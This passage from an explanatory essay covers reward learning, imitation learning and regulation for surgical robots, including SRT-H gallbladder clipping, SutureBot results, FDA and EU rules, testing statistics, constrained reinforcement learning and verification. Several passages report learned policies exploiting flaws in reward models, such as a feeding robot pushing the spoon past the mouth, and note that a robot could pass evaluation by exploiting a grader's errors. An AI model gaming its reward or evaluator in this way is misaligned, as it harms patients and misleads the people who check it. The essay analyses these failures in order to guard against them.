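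In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failed behavior than for the behavior of the robot trained on the true reward, so poor training wasn't the cause. As with the endless Pong rallies in the backflip case, training had led to behavior that the comparisons didn't cover.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, greatly improved the reaching robot. But a designer has to know which inputs are irrelevant, and removing them wouldn't have helped with the spoon, because its position relative to the mouth is relevant. Mistakes in the preferences and missing information about the scene made causal confusion worse.

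### Asking people for their reasons

A preference shows which attempt was better but not why. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a person who always prefers attempts where a robot picks up a large red box to those where it picks up a small blue one. The preference could be about size or color. Their method adds a short reason to the comparison, such as "the cube is larger".

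A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a second network turns each recording into a vector $\phi$ with the same number of dimensions. The program splits the recording's vector into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

If the reason is (1, 0) and the recording is (3, 2), the two parts are (3, 0) and (0, 2). Each part contributes to the reward. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to make the first part's contribution explain the preference. The stricter of two versions also pushes the second part's contribution to be equal for both recordings, so that color can't explain the choice.

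The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks in which the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. The researchers then swapped the colors and measured how often the reward model, which used camera images, still gave the right attempt the higher score.

| Task | Preferences only | Preferences with reasons |
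|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 59% | 98% |

The gains were smaller when the reward model received the simulator's state instead of images, and for pulling, accuracy fell from 91% to 86%. In a test with two tasks, reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons were enough for 78% accuracy at picking up the larger cube after the color swap, compared with 54% for an ordinary reward model trained on that task without reasons.

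A program, rather than people, generated the reasons in these experiments, and all the tests were in simulation. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect. A surgeon might give the most obvious reason for preferring one attempt and leave out another reason that matters just as much.

People's reasons for their preferences may also fail to correct the error in the feeding task. A person would probably say that the spoon got closer to the mouth, but while the spoon stays in front of the face, that reason fits the signed difference as well as the true distance. The reward model could distinguish the two only if the comparisons included a spoon behind the head. Tien and colleagues likewise recommend collecting data with wider coverage and asking people further questions during learning.

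## A robot that performed gallbladder surgery steps without a reward function

A robot trained without a reward function can't exploit flaws in one. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Stanford trained a da Vinci robot to perform a central part of gallbladder removal by imitation learning alone, copying recorded human demonstrations. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen et al., 2025, *Science Robotics*) reports that the robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test without anyone taking over. Together with the rabbit appendectomies, this is the best evidence that a surgical robot may not need a reward function.

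### Clipping and cutting two tubes

An artery and a duct that carries bile connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. The surgeon closes each tube with clips and cuts between the clips. Axel Krieger, the Johns Hopkins roboticist whose team built the system, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the robot's job was to place three clips on each tube and cut both tubes. It didn't separate the gallbladder from the liver or take it out.

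The team collected demonstrations on organs from butchers. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, people operated the robot for about 17 hours on tissue from 34 pigs, and annotators divided the recordings into roughly 16,000 labeled sequences. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), lists about 18,000. By either count, the average demonstration lasts less than four seconds, so it covers one small task or part of one.

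Two policies learned from these recordings. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest images from the surgical camera and outputs the next task in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also outputs a correction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a flag for whether the robot needs it. The low-level policy receives the correction if the flag is on and the task otherwise. It combines that instruction with images from the surgical camera and two cameras on the robot's wrists, and produces about two seconds of movement.

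To teach corrections, a person put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated the recovery. The flag was on for these recordings and off for ordinary ones. Krieger said predicting the robot's mistakes and adding them to the data was probably the most complex part of the work. The team also fine-tuned the high-level policy with verbal feedback while the robot was running.

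Corrections matter because the procedure has 17 tasks in a row. If each task succeeded 90% of the time, the robot would complete the whole procedure in about 17% of operations ($0.9^{17}$). If it noticed and repaired 95% of its errors, each task would fail 0.5% of the time, and the robot would complete about 92% of operations ($0.995^{17}$).

### Eight gallbladders

The robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*. In one case, the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, and a new instruction redirected it to one. The high-level policy chose the next task with 97% accuracy and set the flag with 95% accuracy, but picked the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction may do little harm if the policy can replace it three seconds later.

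A person still reloaded the clips and changed the instruments, as a surgical nurse normally would. The researchers also compared the robot with one expert surgeon, using instruments modified not to clip or cut so that both could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore didn't test how well their clips held. The robot was nearly 41% slower, partly because the team ran it slowly so that they could intervene, but its movements were smoother and shorter.

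Eight gallbladders are too few to show how often the robot would fail. The policy still worked well when the team added red dye to imitate blood, an appearance it had not been trained on. But the tests used organs removed from the body, and the wrist cameras are too bulky for the small openings of keyhole surgery.

### Why skip the reward

Surgeons know a great deal that they can't express as numbers. If a surgeon keeps the scissors away from the liver and pulls gently on the tissue, the recording shows both habits, even if nobody thinks to name them. The hand-written suturing rewards had no terms for bleeding or stitch strength, but a surgeon's movements already reflect a concern for both.

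Imitation training also doesn't search for behavior that scores well. The Lego arm learned to flip its brick because flipping earned reward, but imitation training doesn't encourage a flip that nobody demonstrated. When the robot fails, the team can record how to recover from that failure, which is easier than adjusting a reward weight that may change everything else the robot does.

Inferring a reward from the demonstrations could then be unnecessary. In the catheter study, a reward inferred from 20 recordings led to success in about half of attempts. The gallbladder team had about 800 times as many recordings, though of much shorter tasks, and used them directly.

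### Every millimeter costs the same

Imitation still minimizes a number, but that number measures the difference from the demonstrator. A common choice is the average absolute error,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{a}_i - a_i \rVert_1$$

where $a_i$ is the recorded action, $\hat{a}_i$ is the policy's prediction and the bars add up the absolute errors in each direction. Nothing in the formula depends on what the error does to the patient.

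Suppose a recording contains 100 movements. One policy is off by 1 mm on all of them, so its average error is 1 mm. Another is off by 0.5 mm on 99 movements and by 20 mm on the one that positions a clip. It puts the clip in the wrong place but scores better, because its average error is only about 0.7 mm. Although the designer chose no penalty for harm, the formula still contains one, which is the same for a millimeter of error beside an artery as for a millimeter in open space. Yee and colleagues saw this problem in the rabbit project, where better predictions of the surgeon's actions came with more strain at the instruments' entry points.

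The formula also treats the demonstrator as correct. If everyone who recorded data pulled a little too hard on the tissue, the policy with the lowest error would do the same. Collecting more data doesn't remove a shared fault, and it can make faults harder to find. *SurgVIL* (2026) extends surgical imitation learning to open-source videos of operations, which greatly increases the number of examples, but someone would still have to check how well each surgeon operated.

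A robot trained by imitation can outperform its demonstrators in some respects. Averaging over thousands of recordings removes individual jerks and hesitations, which may be why the gallbladder robot moved more smoothly than the surgeon. Imitation is much less likely to discover a better technique, whereas policies trained on rewards learned from ranked attempts have far outperformed those attempts. This limitation may matter less in surgery than the other limitations, since a robot that matched a good surgeon every time would be very useful.

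### Three complete stitches out of ten

Suturing requires finer control than clipping, and the same approach has been much less successful at it. *SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares several researchers with the gallbladder work, recorded 1,890 demonstrations on a da Vinci Research Kit, including 454 recoveries from mistakes. The robot has to pick up a needle, drive it through both sides of a wound in an artificial pad, pull the thread through and tie a knot.

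The researchers tested four low-level policies in ten attempts each. One of them, ACT, is a relatively small network that predicts short sequences of movement. The other three are vision-language-action models with extensive earlier training. After a failure, a person reset the scene so that the robot could try the next stage.

| Policy | Pick up needle | Pierce both sides | Pull through | Tie knot | Whole stitch without help | Average entry error |
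|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 9 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 mm |
| π0 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 mm |
| GR00T N1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 mm |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none measured |

Multiplying ACT's four success rates gives 26%, close to its actual result of three complete stitches out of ten. One stage with a low success rate is enough to make most stitches fail. ACT's average error was larger where the needle came out, at 2.6 mm. Haworth and colleagues suggest that the policies lose track of the needle inside the pad because they have no memory of earlier images.

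The results also depended on conditions that a surgeon would hardly notice. ACT picked up the needle in nine of ten attempts under the original lighting, but only three under different lighting and one with different instruments. It completed no stitches with either change.

Data from another operation didn't help much. The researchers trained a version of π0 on 20,000 demonstrations, mostly of gallbladder surgery from the SRT-H project, before training it on suturing. This version learned faster, but it picked up the needle in only four of ten attempts and never pulled the thread through. Ten attempts per policy allow only a rough comparison, but the results don't suggest that many recordings of one procedure make the next one easy.

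### The objective comes back in the test

The demonstrations showed where people had placed past stitches, but the robot couldn't work out from them alone where to place the next one. When ACT had no other information, the needle entered an average of 3.2 mm from the intended point. A person then supplied part of the missing objective by marking the entry and exit points on the camera image, and the error fell to 1.3 mm.

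Haworth and colleagues also had to define success, and they counted a needle pass as successful if the needle pierced the back wall of the wound and then the front wall within 120 seconds, however far it was from the marks. By that measure, ACT did slightly better without the marks (ten successes out of ten) than with them (nine). Choosing a policy by success alone would have meant picking the less accurate one. The researchers measured accuracy separately and acknowledge that later tests will need to consider the depth of the stitch, damage to tissue and tension in the thread.

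Such an omission does less damage in a test than in a reward, because the policy isn't trained to exploit it. But the difference shrinks if a team tries hundreds of policies and keeps the one that scores best, as in the automated searches for reward functions.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a way to run many such tests using a model that generates video of what would happen as the policy moves the instruments. The researchers tried a version of the gallbladder policy on three tasks, on real pig tissue and in generated video. Failures in the video included scissors that missed the duct and an instrument that grabbed and cut the wrong tube. Human raters judged success, and they counted impossible physics in the video as a failure only when it stood in for a poor action by the policy.

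The project also used a trained classifier to judge success automatically. Using the classifier's scores to train a policy would make it a reward model, with the same risks as the one that led a robot to open the wrong drawer. A developer would first need to know how well the classifier distinguishes a cut duct from a cut artery and how often it agrees with people overall.

### Live animals and new rewards in 2026

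Krieger said in July 2025 that live pigs were the next step. In November 2026, Health Data Management reported that Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins had shown a conference audience part of a gallbladder operation that he said a robot had performed on a live pig. A demonstration like this shows that the robot can do the task, but not how reliably it can do it.

The rabbit study suggests that data from dead tissue may be of limited use in living animals. Yee and colleagues found that training first on ex vivo recordings changed none of their policy's decisions in live rabbits. If this also holds for gallbladders, the team may need to collect much of its data again, at greater cost and with fewer chances to stage mistakes.

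*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) applied imitation to a smaller task, testing several policies on managing the thread while a surgeon sews. The results suggest that this help is feasible and would be useful in real operations. The surgeon makes the dangerous movements, so the policy needs much less information about harm.

Some surgical researchers have also moved from recordings to reinforcement learning, which again requires a reward. Liuchen and colleagues combined recordings with reinforcement learning in their storyboard method, using a sparse reward and an extra reward for the furthest phase of each attempt. For longer procedures, Shahid and colleagues describe reinforcement learning systems that split the work among separate policies, much as the gallbladder robot does. One of them, SurgicAI, completes more than half of its simulated suturing procedures,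 whereas a single policy fails.

A team that wanted to improve the gallbladder policy this way could start with a reward for a completed operation, but even that is hard to assign when a supervising surgeon can take over. Suppose the robot misplaces a clip, and the surgeon takes over and finishes well. Counting the whole attempt as a success would reinforce the misplaced clip, while counting it as a failure would discourage the surgeon's repair, which is probably the most useful part of the recording. The team would have to record when the surgeon took over and score the two parts separately. Someone would also have to judge which of the robot's movements caused the problem, since the mistake may have come well before the takeover.

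## What regulators ask of surgical robots that act on their own

As of December 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has draft guidance for surgical robots that a surgeon controls, but none for those that act on their own. The FDA's public page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes a robotically assisted device as "not actually a robot" because it can't operate without direct human control.

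### The draft guidance and the workshop

The FDA published its draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices in September 2026. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), from Medmarc, an insurer of device makers, says the draft covers teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. The draft excludes autonomous robots, robots whose surgeon sits outside the operating room, and interventional catheters. An autonomous thrombectomy robot would therefore be excluded both because it is autonomous and because it uses catheters. It is less clear whether "supervision" could cover the robot in the rabbit appendectomies, which a surgeon supervised from start to finish. The FDA says some of its advice may be relevant to autonomous systems.

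The FDA's draft guidance for surgical robots runs to 50 pages. Its topics include delay between console and instrument, control of position, software, cybersecurity, sterilization, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, match the draft to its other guidance and address questions about animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). The FDA has made finishing the guidance a priority for the fiscal year that began in October (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

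Autonomy can also change the legal route to market. Makers of moderate-risk (Class II) devices usually have to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers of high-risk (Class III) devices generally need premarket approval, for which they must show that the device itself is safe and effective. In the slides *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, FDA official Agler (2026) warns that a Class II device may need premarket approval once its maker adds autonomy. The slides' examples of existing AI devices include Moon Surgical's Maestro, which moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument in the center of the picture, a task in which mistakes are much easier to undo than a bad cut.

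The risks Agler lists include the machine carrying out an error before anyone can stop it, and the surgeon trusting the machine over their own judgment or losing track of the patient's condition. These risks weaken the usual defense of autonomy, that a surgeon is watching. The possible remedies on the slides are validating the algorithm, testing how people use the device, and running bench, animal and clinical studies.

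On December 2 and 3, the FDA held a public workshop on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. According to Medmarc, the FDA planned to discuss what to call these capabilities, which technical considerations matter most, what the probable benefits and risks are, and what future policy should take into account. The FDA was still discussing terminology, which suggests that formal requirements are some way off.

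### Grading devices by independence and harm

A separate FDA discussion paper, from August 2026, proposes two scales for grading each software function in medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the first scale as running from general information, through information that directs someone to act, to action under supervision and finally autonomous action. The second scale rates the harm a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke.

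The FDA wrote the paper mainly with software such as chatbots in mind, and it is unclear whether the agency would treat a robot's vision-language-action model as generative AI. On this grid, a robot that cut an artery without supervision would fall in the highest-risk corner. But the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't say how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring or how the grid relates to the three device classes.

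The paper suggests testing devices somewhat like doctors, first on standard benchmarks and then in increasingly realistic clinical settings. For systems that plan and carry out several steps, one benchmark would check whether a person gets to approve irreversible actions. In gallbladder surgery, the robot would have to pause for approval before each cut.

One proposed clinical test is shadow deployment, in which the device runs during real care but nobody acts on its output. A surgical policy could predict movements while a surgeon operates. This is safe, but it never puts the policy in the situations its own mistakes would create. The rabbit project showed that a policy can predict a surgeon's movements well and still control the instruments badly.

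The paper is not binding. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to implement these ideas. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### European law and the question of the reward

In the European Union, a surgical robot must be certified under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires an outside assessor for all but the lowest-risk devices. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI that is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that needs this outside assessment. The maker must manage risks, keep records, show that the system is accurate and robust, and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from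 August 2027, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them and, separately, leaving AI in medical devices mostly to device law. Neither law has a special route for autonomous surgery.

None of the FDA recommendations or proposals that Kelly, Medmarc and Innolitics describe concern how a developer obtained a policy's reward. The AI Act comes closer, since its list of technical documentation includes "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how the developer collected and labeled the training data. A developer would therefore have to describe the reward and the source of any demonstrations or preferences, but would not have to show that the reward matches what patients want.

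Innolitics reports that, under the FDA's discussion paper, experts who grade a device's outputs should be independent of the company, and the same would apply to a language model used as a grader. This bears indirectly on learned rewards. If a company trains a robot on a reward model's scores and then uses the same model to judge the finished robot, the robot can pass by exploiting the model's errors.

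Examining a robot's reward can help regulators identify which failures to look for. The indifference test from the suturing case, for example, converts a reward's weights into the rate of punctures acceptable under the reward, which a reviewer could compare with the rate surgeons achieve. There is also a case for judging only the robot's behavior, because that is what affects patients, and a robot with a badly written reward may still behave well.

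### Why a good fit isn't evidence of safety

If a developer instead offered the reward model's accuracy as evidence of safety, even 97% agreement with surgeons on new comparisons would not be enough. The feeding robot's reward model was about that accurate, and the robot still learned to push the spoon past the person's mouth, because training led to behavior that the recordings didn't cover. The checks from the drawer case can catch some errors in the reward model before training, but only for failures that somebody has thought to label.

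The finished policy therefore needs tests that measure harm directly, without using the reward. How much they can show depends on the number of trials. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

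$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well once $n$ is above about 30.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The gallbladder robot's eight successes belong in the first row. They show that the method works, but they don't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in three. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 trials if one fails.

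Comparing a robot with surgeons takes even more patients. If surgeons cause a certain injury in 1% of operations and a robot would halve that rate, a clinical trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A simulator can run 3,000 trials overnight, but the result applies only to the simulator. If it doesn't model the vessels behind the tissue, the trials can't measure how often the robot would puncture one. The formula also assumes that test cases resemble future patients, so 3,000 operations on healthy young pigs are weak evidence of how the robot would perform on an 80-year-old person with an inflamed gallbladder.

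The count also restarts, at least in part, whenever the developer retrains the policy. Arnold & Porter describe several ways the FDA might handle such changes, from letting the company keep its own records to requiring authorization before each update. One is a plan that the FDA approves in advance, specifying which changes the company may make and how it will test them.

### Testing after the robot is on sale

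Since large trials are slow and expensive, the FDA asked in its discussion paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money under this approach, strongly favors it. The firm argues that a study before launch tests one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted.

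Both points about evidence are fair, but in surgery the failures that monitoring catches are injuries. Suppose the FDA allowed a robot to be sold after 300 trials without a serious injury, and its true rate of serious injury was 1%. About 30 of the next 3,000 patients would be seriously injured. Monitoring could stop this early if hospitals reported each injury quickly and recognized the robot as the cause, but some leaks and infections take weeks to appear. Relying on monitoring looks more reasonable for a function such as moving the camera, where an error usually causes a delay of a few seconds.

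### Keeping critical limits out of the reward

Testing can't easily reach very low failure rates, so engineers also try to prevent certain failures by design. In constrained reinforcement learning, the reward covers the task, and a separate cost $c_t$ measures harm. The aim is to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

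where $d$ is the highest average cost the designer allows. If $c_t$ is 1 for a puncture and 0 otherwise, then without discounting $d = 0.01$ means at most one puncture per 100 stitches, on average.

A common way to solve this is to attach a price $\lambda$ to the cost and let the program adjust it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the current policy's average cost and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The penalty on harm rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays within it.

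In the suturing case, the careful method succeeds in 70% of attempts and the fast one in 95%. This example assumes that the fast method punctures a vessel in 10% of attempts, success earns a reward of 10, the limit is 1%, and $\eta$ is 100.

| Price of a puncture | Fast method | Careful method | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 7 | Fast |
| 9 | 8.6 | 7 | Fast |
| 18 | 7.7 | 7 | Fast |
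| 27 | 6.8 | 7 | Careful |

The penalty then falls until the fast method scores higher again, and it keeps fluctuating around 25, the value at which the two methods tie. The designer has chosen an acceptable risk, which a surgeon or patient can discuss, and the program has calculated the penalty in points.

A limit on the average puncture rate protects patients as a group but not each patient. In this example, the best policy under the formula uses the fast method on one patient in ten, chosen at random, and the careful method on the rest. The average puncture rate is then exactly 1%, but each patient who gets the fast method faces a risk of 10%. A designer who wants to protect every patient has to limit the risk in each operation or check every movement.

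A separate program can do the second of these by blocking any movement that would break a limit, whatever the policy has learned. The joint safeguard that stopped the robot in one of the rabbit operations worked this way. A false alarm does less harm than an injury if a surgeon is ready to take over, but it could be dangerous if nobody is. Explicit safety constraints are still rare in surgical reinforcement learning, though the 2026 work on shared control is one exception.

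### Proving what a policy will do

Formal verification means trying to prove that a policy stays within a limit for every input in a given range, including untested ones. Suppose a tiny network moves an instrument toward an artery by $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ millimeters, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The largest movement is 2 mm, when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0. This proves, without any trials, that the network stays within a 3 mm limit for every input in that range.

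With a limit of 1.5 mm, the proof fails. The program then divides the inputs into smaller ranges and checks each one to show where the violations are. Violations occur in 6.25% of the input range. This percentage isn't the chance of a violation during surgery, because some inputs occur far more often than others.

Pore and colleagues had used imitation to train a robot to pull tissue aside. In a second paper from 2021, they used reinforcement learning with safety constraints for the same kind of task in simulation, then calculated the probability of unsafe configurations with a verification program. They reported that the analysis guaranteed, with high confidence, that the instruments would stay in the safe workspace and avoid hazardous contact with other anatomy.

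Some of the same researchers later combined constrained reinforcement learning with verification on a simulated colonoscopy (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023). They trained 300 policies, and verification identified three as entirely safe. So constrained training alone did not guarantee safety, and a developer who chose a policy by its average performance would probably have chosen one that could break the limits.

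These proofs cover how the network responds to its inputs, so they don't rule out errors in those inputs. If the robot's estimate of an instrument's position is off by 5 mm, a verified policy can still cut the artery. Verification also becomes much harder as networks grow, and the policies in the gallbladder and suturing work take in camera images, which have far more possible values than a short list of positions.

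### Inferring limits from demonstrations

Surgeons may follow limits that they never state, and a program can try to infer them. Scobee and Sastry (2020) extended the maximum entropy method from the helicopter case to infer such limits. Their program starts with a known reward and looks for high-scoring behavior that experts avoid.

Suppose a short path over a vessel has a return of −3 and a path around it has −5. Under the maximum entropy formula, an expert will take the short path 88% of the time. The probability that ten demonstrations all go around is then about 1 in 1.7 billion under the known reward. A rule against crossing the vessel raises that probability to 1, so if all ten do go around, the program adds the rule.

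The inference depends on the known reward being right. If the surgeon went around only to get a better view, the program would forbid a safe path. The program also can't find a limit that the experts had no reason to approach, just as the demonstrations in a kitchen without a cat couldn't show the danger to one.

The 2025 catheter study used a simpler method to set its force threshold from demonstrations. Exceeding the threshold added a penalty to the reward, which faster progress could still outweigh. A hard limit at the same threshold would have stopped the movement.

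### Limits also have to be written and measured

The main objection to all these methods is that someone still has to decide how much force is too much and where the instrument may not go, and the robot still has to measure both. Most surgical policies can't measure force, and a forbidden zone around an artery has to move when the tissue does.

A few limits on a robot's behavior are much easier to state and check than a whole objective. Surgeons can agree that an instrument shouldn't enter the aorta even if they disagree about what makes a dissection elegant. Engineers can test a force limit on a bench by pressing the instrument against a sensor, and the limit stays the same when they retrain the policy. A force limit also gives a regulator something definite to inspect, unlike a reward model with billions of parameters.

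I find the reply convincing for injuries caused by force or by reaching the wrong place.

Limits on force and working area protect less well against errors of judgment. A robot can gently clip the wrong duct without breaking either limit, and the patient may need another operation to repair the damage.
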